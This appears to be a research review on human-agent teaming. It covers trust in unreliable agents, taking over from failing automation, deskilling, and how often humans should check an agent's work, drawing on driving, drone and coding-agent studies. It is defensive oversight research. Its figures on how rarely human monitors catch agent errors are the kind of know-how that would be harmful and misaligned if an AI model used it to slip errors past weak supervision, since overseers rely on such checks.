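| Early | 125 | 11 |
| Middle | 181 | 17 |
| Late | 94 | 11 |

Participants switched most when the agent's reliability dropped midway through. More than 90% of switches did not follow a warning, so participants were seldom reacting directly to an announced mistake.

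The evidence on how quickly people respond to a drop in reliability is contradictory. According to Kaniarasu and colleagues, participants took twice as long to leave autonomous driving after a drop in the middle as after an early one. Among switches that followed a warning, however, responses were slowest after early drops, and participants had heard more warnings before acting. The researchers infer that people are slow to recognise a drop near the start. This is plausible because a new user has no record of good performance to compare it with, but the inference rests on fewer than 40 switches.

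Participants who accumulated more warnings before switching trusted the robot less but used its full autonomy more. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures cannot tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way to drive. Greater use of full autonomy could also have caused the extra warnings, because it gave an unreliable robot more chances to go wrong. In either case, low trust did not reliably lead people to take manual control.

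In a follow-up experiment, published in 2013, the team also tracked trust during the runs. *Designing Robots for Humans*, a slide presentation by Yanco, one of the researchers, gives the main results. Twelve people drove the robot without information about its state. Early drops in reliability damaged trust during the run differently from middle or late ones, and surveys afterwards could hide this difference because people give extra weight to how a run begins and ends. Asking the commander about trust only at the end of a shift could therefore miss a period of low trust.

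Another 16 people had an indicator that gave feedback about the robot. Their trust was no different from the first group's, but they allocated control better. They also switched more often and had a higher workload. Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. The indicator may not explain the whole difference between the groups, because the people with it were 22 on average and those without it were 37. According to a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, operators trusted the robot more when they had less situation awareness, which is worrying for a commander whose screens are nearly empty most of the time.

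A bad start may have lasting effects on trust. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* predicts, based on an earlier experiment, that if people first use an automated aid when it is least reliable, their trust in it will fall even while it improves. If that is right, the commander should not first use a drone in fog, when it is less reliable.

### Whether one agent's failures affect trust in another

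A commander with several drones needs to trust each one separately, just as the team needs a separate record for each. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) show how people's trust ratings change between agents of different quality. In each of 63 trials, 80 participants had 20 seconds to search a hidden grid for odd-coloured circles, with an agent searching beside them. Each agent reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it had found. Participants could identify the agents by colour but had to discover how good each one was. They rated their trust after every trial.

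One group met agents of different capability in quick succession, while the other worked with agents at one capability level for 21 trials before moving to the next. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that 0 was that person's lowest rating and 1 the highest.

| Share of finds that the agent reported | Average trust, agents mixed | Average trust, one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
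| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Participants clearly told the agents apart, even when the agents alternated. The best agent's trust rating was only 0.04 lower in the mixed group, and the weakest agent's rating was lower by the same amount. This is an indirect comparison between different people, but it gives little sign that the weak agents' failures badly damaged trust in the best one.

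Dekarske and colleagues then compared two ways to predict trust. A regression used only the present agent's capability, while a time-series model also used errors in earlier predictions and the recent course of trust. Compared with the regression, the time-series model reduced the typical error from 0.097 to 0.067 in the mixed group and from 0.062 to 0.048 in the other group. These figures appear to describe each group's average ratings. Individual ratings varied far more, and capability explained only about a fifth of their variation.

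The time-series model did not transfer well between groups. When fitted to the mixed group and used to predict the other, it had an error of 0.067, slightly worse than plain regression. In the opposite direction its error was 0.094, barely better than plain regression. Dekarske and colleagues attribute strong cycles in the ratings to the design of the study, so the model's dependence on earlier ratings may not reflect trust carrying over between agents, even though the previous rating in the mixed group usually concerned a different agent. No agent's capability changed, so the experiment is better evidence of how people tell agents apart than of how they notice that one has degraded.

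Chung and colleagues came closer to a direct test with 30 teams of two people and two agents. The people searched for coloured blocks and told the agents to move them. Both agents were fully reliable, both were 50% reliable, or there was one of each. After each of ten trials, participants rated their trust in every teammate and in the team as a whole. Teams that finished faster trusted the team more, agreed more closely in their ratings and communicated more effectively.

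Those associations do not show whether the unreliable agent in a mixed pair lowered trust in the reliable one. Testing that would require comparing ratings of a fully reliable agent in a mixed pair with ratings of the same kind of agent in a perfect pair. The associations also do not show that trust made teams faster, because finishing quickly gives a team good reason to trust itself.

Some spillover would be sensible. If fog has caused one drone to fail, the commander should expect trouble from every drone in that fog, and a faulty software update could affect the whole fleet. But mud on one drone's lens is no reason to distrust the others, and taking work from a healthy drone because of it loses the usual 5 units per contact. The commander therefore needs to know the cause of the errors as well as their rate.

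### How users of a coding agent change their supervision

Laboratory participants spend at most a few days with a machine, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) followed how people supervise Claude Code over hundreds of sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

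Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which is close to management by exception.

The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

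The same curves could have several other explanations. Claude Code then required approval for each action by default, so new users started at one end of the scale and had little room to move except towards more automatic approval. Some may have learned where the setting was, or grown tired of approving almost every prompt, without trusting the agent more. The default has since changed to auto mode, and new users' behaviour under it would help to show how much of the old trend came from the settings.

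Selection may also explain the curves. They cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to give the agent more independence from their first week. Following the same people from their first session would show how much of the change comes from individuals changing their habits and how much from lighter users dropping out of the data.

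Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, a possibility Anthropic raises. A rough calculation suggests that the change in approval alone does not explain the rise in interruptions. If users who approve automatically and users who don't each had a fixed interruption rate, a shift from 20% to 40% automatic approval would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% only if those rates were about 21% and 1%. The calculation mixes shares of sessions with shares of turns, but a twentyfold difference seems large, so people's tasks or habits of interrupting probably changed as well.

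Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) allows a partial check. It examined about 400,000 sessions and rated each user's knowledge of the task. A novice's prompt typically set off five actions by the agent, and an expert's set off 12. After controls for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the number of actions, or about 41% in total, compared with 140% without controls. Differences in tasks and users seem to account for much but not all of the gap. However, knowledge of a task is not the same as experience with the tool, and the study did not test approvals or interruptions in this way.

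Management by exception only partly describes the relationship, because people still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made about 80% of those about how to do it. Users still assign the work, then manage by exception during each task.

None of these figures shows whether users' trust was calibrated. Anthropic argues that models could handle more independence than people give them. It cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas 99.9% of turns in Claude Code ended within about 42 minutes. But METR's estimate measures human working time, as Anthropic acknowledges, and is for a success rate of 50%. A user could reasonably refuse to leave an agent alone on a task that it fails half the time. The data on approvals and interruptions also end before Claude Code's quality fell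 in spring 2026, so they cannot show how quickly users gave it less independence in response.

### The proposed ladder of trust

Some researchers want teams to allocate tasks using an explicit measure of trust instead of a person's private judgement. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose a "ladder of trust" on which each team member moves up or down as teammates' experience of it changes. A member's score combines *capability*, whether it can do the task now; *predictability*, how likely it is to succeed; and *integrity*, whether it respects the team's goals and its legal and ethical limits. If the most capable member has a low score, the team may give the task to the next most suitable one.

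Baber and colleagues illustrate the idea with four software agents in a simulated maze. One leads, one collects tokens, one uses gates and one helps the others. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 3 on every function, depending on how much assistance it would need. They report that a combined measure of trust rises and falls during the simulation.

The simulation shows that a program can calculate such a score. The researchers assigned the points themselves, no people took part, and the paper gives no numerical comparison with another way of allocating tasks. The simulation therefore does not show that human trust behaves like a ladder, or that a team would perform better by using one.

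A single total also loses the specificity that Lee and See consider important. In the maze, the collector and the helper both score 9 points as performers, but the helper cannot collect tokens. A drone that flies excellently but classifies poorly could keep a respectable total while mislabeling one contact in ten. Separate scores for each function would avoid this, as long as somebody updates them from checked results.

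## Taking over from a failing agent

A team that decides to replace a failing agent with a person still has to carry out the *takeover*, in which the person gets control of a task the agent has already started. This is harder than giving the person the next task, because the situation keeps changing while the person catches up.

### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a drone is tracking an unidentified vehicle, and the drone's camera fails 40 seconds before the vehicle reaches the base's gate. The times in this example are invented.

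| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The camera stops working | 0 seconds |
| Alert | The drone's software detects the fault and sounds an alarm | 5 seconds |
| Attention | The commander stops other work and looks at the screen | 3 seconds |
| Understanding | The commander works out where the vehicle is and what the drone had learned about it | 12 seconds |
| Action | The commander decides to close the gate and gives the order | 5 seconds |
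| Stabilisation | The gate closes | 10 seconds |

The last four stages take 30 seconds. The alarm leaves 35, so the commander has 5 to spare. If the software needed 15 seconds to detect the fault, only 25 would remain and the vehicle would get through. The general condition is:

time from alert to deadline ≥ attention + understanding + action + stabilisation

An agent that cannot guarantee this much warning must be able to reach a safe state on its own. For example, the drone could close the gate itself if the commander has not responded when 10 seconds remain.

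Both safeguards depend on detecting the failure. A drone with mud on its lens may raise no alarm, and the cumulative-sum test needs an average of 43 checked contacts to reveal the problem. Most measurements of takeovers start at the alert, so they leave out the time before the failure is detected.

### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in automated driving. Some cars can drive themselves under limited conditions while the driver reads or watches a film, but the driver has to take over when the car reaches its limits. The *time budget* is the time between the car's request and the moment it reaches the limit, such as a crash blocking the lane. *Takeover time* runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It includes the time the driver needs to turn their attention to the road, understand the situation and start to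 act, but not the time they then need to stabilise the car.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they probably saw no need to hurry. Drivers with time to spare often check the mirrors or adjust their position before taking control.

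Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 seconds |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
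| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Handheld devices delay drivers partly because drivers have to move their arms back to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and processing the request. Age made no consistent difference.

An average is a poor basis for a time budget, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest and crashes depend on the slowest. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and report that real cars can give substantially different results. They calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported.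 None of these figures transfers directly to the base commander, who may need far longer than a driver because a driver can see the road at a glance.

### Control after the takeover

A driver who takes the wheel within a second may still swerve. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, links faster takeovers to harsher acceleration and braking, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. In the simulator experiment in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), situation awareness helped drivers respond quickly but was not the main influence on how well they then drove.

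Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, measured both how quickly and how well drivers took over from an automated car. In a simulator, 57 people each completed nine takeovers at 100 km/h. They played a memory game until the car signalled them to take over, 7 seconds before it would reach a crash in their lane. They then had to change lanes to avoid it. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. Harder memory games also brought them closer to a collision and made the takeover feel riskier, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

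Drivers performed best when they had 5 or 6 seconds left after retaking control, and Liang and colleagues recommend a buffer of about that length. But every driver had the same 7 seconds, so those with 5 or 6 left had responded within 1 or 2. They may have been better drivers or faced easier situations, so the experiment does not show that a slow driver would do equally well with a longer warning. The fixed deadline also explains how quick responses can go with smooth driving here and harsh driving in other experiments. When everyone has the same deadline, a quick response leaves more time to manoeuvre, but across experiments a quick response may just mean that the danger was closer.

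Afterwards, the drivers said how much time they would have liked. Their answers roughly followed this formula:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who took 2 seconds to respond would want 7.9 seconds in total, and one who took 4 would want 9.6. Liang and colleagues propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 if it is longer. This rule came 13% closer to drivers' preferences than a fixed 7 seconds, although the researchers tested it on the data they had used to create it. The total time also drops awkwardly when the prediction passes 3 seconds, so a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while one at 3.1 would get 8.40.

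The 2026 review points to a similar buffer. Earlier studies suggested time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, which allowed an average of 2.65 seconds for the takeover and 6.00 seconds for what follows. Those studies had different aims, and some put comfort first. The review also warns that drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

Some cars on the road give much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars alerted the driver only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. Even the fastest average that Zhang and colleagues collected was longer.

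### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. It requires these systems to warn the driver and to have a fallback if the driver does not respond.

The warning is a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take back control. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event without the driver's help. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or bad weather, and for a fault in the system, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The takeover then proceeds as follows:

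1. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and shuts off films and other distractions on its built-in displays.
2. It keeps driving while it waits, and may slow down.
3. After 4 seconds at most, it makes the warning stronger and includes a physical signal such as vibration.
4. It gives up control when the driver holds the wheel and is paying attention to the road, or overrides the system by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.
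5. If the driver does not respond, it starts a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, at the earliest 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 metres per second squared and stops in the safest place it can reach.

After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. Once it has stopped this way, the driver cannot reactivate the system without restarting the engine.

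Ten seconds is slightly more than the 8.65 seconds that the review's averages add up to. The car must wait at least that long for the driver to take over, but those ten seconds may not be free of danger. If a load falls off a lorry just ahead, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and another 160 while braking to a stop, so it must be able to drive safely for more than 500 metres after detecting that it needs help. A car that can no longer detect the road properly may be unable to do this, which is why severe failures have a separate rule.

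The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before any problem arises. The car must warn the driver unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand. A drone could likewise prompt its commander from time to time to confirm that somebody is there to take over.

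These requirements come from the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. United Nations records list 57 parties to the regulation. They also list further amendments in every year since, most recently in January 2026, so details may have changed. *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), listed in the vehicle rules database GlobalAutoRegs, would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving. In September 2026, the United Kingdom and Germany proposed revising the rules on manufacturers' safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

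### Losing the skill to take over

Most drivers today learned to drive without automation and still drive themselves much of the time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can deprive people of this kind of experience. Designers automate the work they know how to automate, which leaves people with tiring monitoring and rare, difficult interventions. The machine does the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than manual operators, even though they seem to have less to do.

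Loss of skill could remove the commander's reason for taking over from the drone. If months without practice raised the commander's error rate from 4% to 8%, it would be better to leave the task with the degraded drone. The contacts left for the commander may also be unusually hard, since drones tend to fail in conditions such as fog.

In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (2026), a review, Josten likewise warns that complacency and fading skills make it harder to regain manual control. Direct evidence from people at work is scarcer. One of the few tests is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The researchers compared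 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

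The result fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study cannot show that using AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Another change at the centres could have caused it. For example, the centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

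Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may have kept their ability but searched less thoroughly because they had become used to having help. Comparing doctors who switch to AI at different times, and testing them all on the same recorded examinations, would help separate these explanations. The doctors in the study also worked without AI from the start of an examination, which is easier than taking over halfway through.

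### When teammates have to work around the failure

Sometimes nobody can replace the failing agent, so its teammates have to help it through the problem. Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and colleagues at Arizona State University studied this with teams flying a simulated reconnaissance aircraft. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) describes an experiment with 22 teams. In each, one participant planned the route and another took photographs. The experimenters told them that the pilot was a synthetic teammate (a software agent that fills a role in the team), but it was a trained experimenter in another room who imitated the software, including its limited language and its failure to confirm that it had understood. The team communicated only by text.

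Each team flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one to two weeks apart. The first mission was normal, and the researchers then introduced failures.

| Failure | What went wrong | How the team could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The photographer or pilot lost information about the aircraft, such as its speed and height | A teammate who still had the information shared it |
| Comprehension | The pilot misunderstood some or all of the information about a target | Teammates kept repeating it |
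| Moving on | The pilot left a target before the photographer had taken a picture | A teammate told the pilot to go back |
| Cyber-attack | The pilot flew towards enemy territory | A teammate contacted the intelligence service |

The measure of recovery was the number of failures each team overcame. Missions 2 to 9 contained two failures each, and the last mission contained three. Among the 19 teams that Lematta analysed, the five best overcame an average of 1.8 per mission, the middle seven 1.4 and the weakest seven 1.1. Even the weakest group therefore overcame more than half of the failures on average. The researchers had grouped the teams by performance, so some difference between the groups is unsurprising. The count does not show how long each recovery took.

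Lematta expected the best teams to experiment more with how they communicated, and counted non-routine messages whose content, sender or recipient was new. The best teams sent about 46 per mission and the middle group sent 22, but the weakest teams sent 36, so trying new messages was not enough by itself. Teams sent 43 in the first mission, which had no failures, so many of the new messages may have come from people getting used to the task.

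Earlier experiments in the same project suggest that the kind of communication matters. As Lematta recounts, McNeese and colleagues found that teams with a synthetic pilot did about as well as teams of inexperienced people, but worse than teams led by an experienced human pilot. Teams with the synthetic pilot asked for information more than they volunteered it, and people seemed to copy the pilot's failure to anticipate what teammates needed. Demir and colleagues found that teams that volunteered information more than they asked for it had better situation awareness during failures. An agent that regularly reports what it is doing could make its failures easier to handle.

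### Preparing for a takeover

An early warning helps because it gives the person more time, even though people with more time tend to respond more slowly. The commander's alarm should include a sound or vibration, because drivers respond about 1.4 seconds later when the signal is only visual, and somebody working away from the screen could miss it for much longer.

A display of what the agent was doing should shorten the understanding stage. The TNO prototype provides part of this by opening camera feeds when something important happens. For a takeover, the commander would also need to see the drone's last classification and when its data became unreliable. If such a display cut the understanding stage from 12 seconds to 6 in the gate example, the human stages would take 24 seconds in total, so even the slow alarm, which leaves 25 seconds, would come early enough.

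The driving studies offer only limited support for such displays. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time* links head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view, with takeover times about 15% shorter. But Zhang and colleagues found that alerts showing the hazard's location made almost no difference to takeover time. They suggest such alerts could still improve the quality of control.

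Practice has a clearer effect on speed, since drivers respond about a second faster on their second takeover. That shows the benefit of recent practice but not how long it lasts. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that is impossible, practice in a simulator.

If the commander classifies one contact in 20 while the drone is healthy, this practice adds an average loss of 0.25 units per contact. Suppose it keeps the commander's error rate at 4% instead of letting it rise to 7%. It then prevents an average loss of 3 units on each contact the commander handles after a takeover, which offsets the added loss if there is at least one such contact for every 12 that arrive while the drone is healthy. The commander could practice on recorded contacts without risking real mistakes, and could concentrate on fog, dusk and other conditions in which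 the drone is most likely to fail.

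## How much human monitoring is needed

A commander can take over from a failing drone only after somebody notices the failure, and watching for failures takes attention that the commander could give to other work. How much monitoring is worthwhile depends on how often the drone makes errors, how serious those errors are, and how well the commander can spot them.

### When a check is worth its cost

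The *detection rate* is the share of an agent's errors that its monitor catches. Checking a result is worthwhile when

agent's error rate × detection rate × cost of an error > cost of the check

A check is worthwhile when it prevents more loss, on average, than it causes. An error by the drone causes a loss of 100 units and a check causes a loss of 1, so if the monitor catches 70% of errors, checking is worthwhile once the drone's error rate exceeds 1.4%. If the monitor catches only 13.6%, the rate that Anthropic measured among people approving a coding agent's commands, the drone's error rate must exceed 7.4%.

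| Expected cost per contact | Drone errs 2% of the time | Drone errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Drone alone | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Drone, with a monitor who catches 70% of errors | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Drone, with a monitor who catches 13.6% of errors | 2.7 | 9.6 |
| Person does the task | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A good monitor changes who should do the task. Without supervision, a person should replace the drone once its error rate passes 7%. If the monitor catches 70% of errors, the supervised drone remains better than the person until its error rate reaches 20%, so between those rates the commander should keep the drone at work and check everything it does. With the weaker monitor, the team does better to leave the drone unsupervised below a 7% error rate and use a person above it. In this example, checking is never the best option if the monitor catches fewer than about one error in seven.

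These figures assume that the monitor corrects every error they catch and never overrules a correct result. If the monitor overruled 1% of correct classifications, the threshold would rise from 1.4% to 2.8%. If half of the errors come to light only after the base has acted on them, the threshold is 2.9%. Approving each classification beforehand avoids that problem but delays the drone's work, and if the delay causes a loss of half a unit per contact, the threshold is 2.1%. Higher stakes lower the threshold, so at 1,000 units per error, the better monitor should check any drone that errs more than about once in 700 contacts.

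The commander can check only the contacts that the drone is most likely to misclassify. In the earlier example, the healthy drone misclassified 11% of distant vehicles, which made up a tenth of all contacts, and 1% of the rest. If checks catch 70% of errors, checking a distant vehicle saves 7.7 units on average and checking any other contact saves 0.7, so only the distant vehicles are worth checking. Checking only those brings the cost of 100 contacts to 133 units, compared with 200 without checks and 160 if the commander either checks everything or classifies the distant vehicles personally.

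### Checking to learn whether the agent has changed

The results of checks also show whether an agent's reliability has changed. A team that considered only the errors each check corrects might miss such a change. If a drone errs 1% of the time, a check by the better monitor prevents a loss of 0.7 units but uses 1, so the commander would stop checking. If mud then covered the drone's lens, the commander would have no checked results to reveal the problem.

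The cumulative-sum test needs an average of 43 checked contacts to detect a rise from 2% to 10%. If the commander checks one contact in ten, the delay is about 430 contacts. At a loss of 3 units per contact, the total loss is about 1,290 units. Checking one contact in a hundred would increase the delay to 4,300 contacts and the loss to 12,900 units.

More checking shortens the delay but costs more on all the days when nothing is wrong. Suppose staff check contacts the next morning, when the base knows what each vehicle really was. Such checks reveal every error but come too late to correct any. Leaving false alarms aside, the cheapest share to check is

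√(checks needed to detect a change × loss per contact until then ÷ (contacts between failures × cost of a check))

If the drone degrades once every 10,000 contacts, the share of contacts to check is √(43 × 3 ÷ 10,000), or about one in nine. If it degrades a quarter as often, the share halves. The share never reaches zero, so even a very good agent needs some minimum level of checking, or *floor*. The team doesn't have to set the floor precisely, because checking one contact in five instead of one in nine would raise the combined loss from checks and delay by only about 16%.

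A monitor who misses errors lengthens the delay. The test needs about 60 checked contacts if the monitor catches 70% of errors and more than 300 if the monitor catches 13.6%, even if the team adjusts the test to allow for the misses.

The minimum checks should be on randomly chosen contacts. A commander who checks only the results the drone marks as uncertain would miss that it has started misidentifying a new type of vehicle with high confidence.

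### What each mode requires

The two purposes of checking together give a rough monitoring requirement for each mode.

| Mode | Checks to catch errors | Checks to detect a change | Other attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel performance | None as a matter of routine | A random sample, such as one contact in ten | Coordination |
| Management by exception | Results that are likely to be wrong, and every result after an alarm | The same random sample | Answering requests for help |
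| Training | Every result | No extra checks needed | Feedback on each error |
| Tasking | Depends on how well the agent does its tasks | The same random sample | Choosing every task |

Parallel performance suits an agent whose individual results are not worth checking. The healthy drone is a borderline case because, at a 2% error rate, checking every contact saves 0.4 units per contact if the monitor catches 70% of errors, but nothing if the monitor catches half of them.

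Under management by exception, the commander adds checks where errors are likely, such as on distant vehicles. After an alarm, the commander can check every result so that the drone keeps working while somebody looks for the cause. With a 10% error rate, the commander has to catch more than 40% of the errors for this to work better than taking over the classifying.

During training, the agent learns from corrections, so a check can prevent later errors as well as the one it catches. Checking everything may therefore be worthwhile even if the errors caught would not justify the effort on their own. In tasking, the number of checks should depend on the agent's error rate, as in any other mode, because giving a drone its orders does not show the commander whether it carries them out well.

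Circumstances can limit what a team can check. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a soldier and a ground robot searching houses under high risk but moderate time pressure. They suggest that the robot volunteer updates and ask for confirmation regularly, taking the soldier's state of mind into account. In another scenario, underwater vehicles hunt for sea mines. Communication underwater is poor, so the vehicles may have to solve problems without contact, and the team has to agree beforehand on what the vehicles should do in unexpected situations. People can check much of this work only afterwards.

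### How well people notice failures

The 70% detection rate is an invented figure, and laboratory results suggest it is too high for someone who has other work to do. The best-known evidence comes from Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America, which used a simplified flight simulator. Participants kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected any that went out of range. The software missed some of these malfunctions, and participants had ten seconds to spot and correct each one it missed.

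*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In the constant condition, the software caught 14 of them in every block for half of the participants and nine in every block for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next, so its average reliability was about the same. The researchers told everyone that the software was not completely reliable.

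The detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block in the variable condition but stayed low in the constant condition. The difference was significant in every block except the first. For the final 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. People in the constant condition then improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report two experiments with 40 people in total. They conclude that constant software reliability made people substantially worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes, which they attribute to *complacency*, a lack of watchfulness caused by assuming without good reason that all is well. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied.

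Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme, reports that participants with other tasks to do caught about 32% of the software's failures, although they had caught over 75% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges without its help. The drop was smaller for eight experienced pilots, from about 70% to about 55%.

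If these rates carried over to the degraded drone, the pilots would be good enough to supervise it, at a cost of 5.5 units per contact. The others would not, because their supervision would cost 7.8 units, more than the 7 for doing the work themselves. This comparison is only a rough guide, since watching gauges differs from judging pictures of vehicles.

One result counts against the idea that people relax because automation is good. In the constant condition, participants whose software caught nine of the 16 malfunctions in each block were no better at spotting the rest than those whose software caught 14, even though they had seven chances per block to learn that it was poor. Consistent reliability seems to have dulled their attention more than high reliability did, at least within that range. A drone that errs 2% of the time for weeks and then degrades would resemble the constant condition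 until it fails, which is when the commander most needs to be alert.

Detection also seems to depend on which task the software performs. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues planted small deviations in software that had taken over one of the three tasks, then asked people what they had noticed. People reported 50% of the deviations in target tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management, the most complex of the three.

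Later experiments used more reliable systems. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman again found poor monitoring when people had to watch an automated system for a single failure. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that people monitored less well as the system became more reliable. But other researchers have found that people adapt their monitoring to a system's reliability quite well.

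Researchers also disagree about whether missed failures show complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure is little evidence of complacency by itself, because someone with several tasks must sometimes look away from the gauges and may miss a failure that happens then. Moving attention from reliable software to a task that nobody else is doing can be sensible. On this view, people are complacent only if they check the gauges less often than the best strategy would require.

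*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the best way to divide attention in the flight simulator. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the software was. In earlier data, people whose software was consistently highly reliable had divided their attention in ways that carried a higher penalty than those used by people in other conditions. This supports the claim that they were complacent, but only if the model's penalties match what the participants were trying to achieve.

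The disagreement affects whether a team should schedule more checks. If commanders miss errors because they aren't looking, requiring them to examine one contact in ten would help. If they look at a wrong classification and still accept it, more checks would add work but catch few errors.

### Brief returns to manual work

Sustained attention declines quickly, and wanting to do well often doesn't prevent this. The Navy programme instead tried giving the task back to the person for a while. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people use the same simulator for three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, some participants watched the gauges without software for ten minutes. Everyone in one group did this, but in another group only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did.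 A control group kept the software throughout.

An early account in Morrison's collection reports that detection averaged about 35% in all groups during the first 40 minutes. In the two groups that could be given a period of manual control, detection averaged about 62% afterwards, with little difference between them. The benefit faded with time. In a further experiment with a second manual period half an hour after the first, detection stayed higher than it had been before. Experienced pilots also benefited from a single manual period.

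Very frequent changes may harm performance. In another of the Navy experiments, people could automate the tracking task for two minutes at a time, and did so between three and ten times in 20 minutes. In preliminary results, performance was worse when there were more switches.

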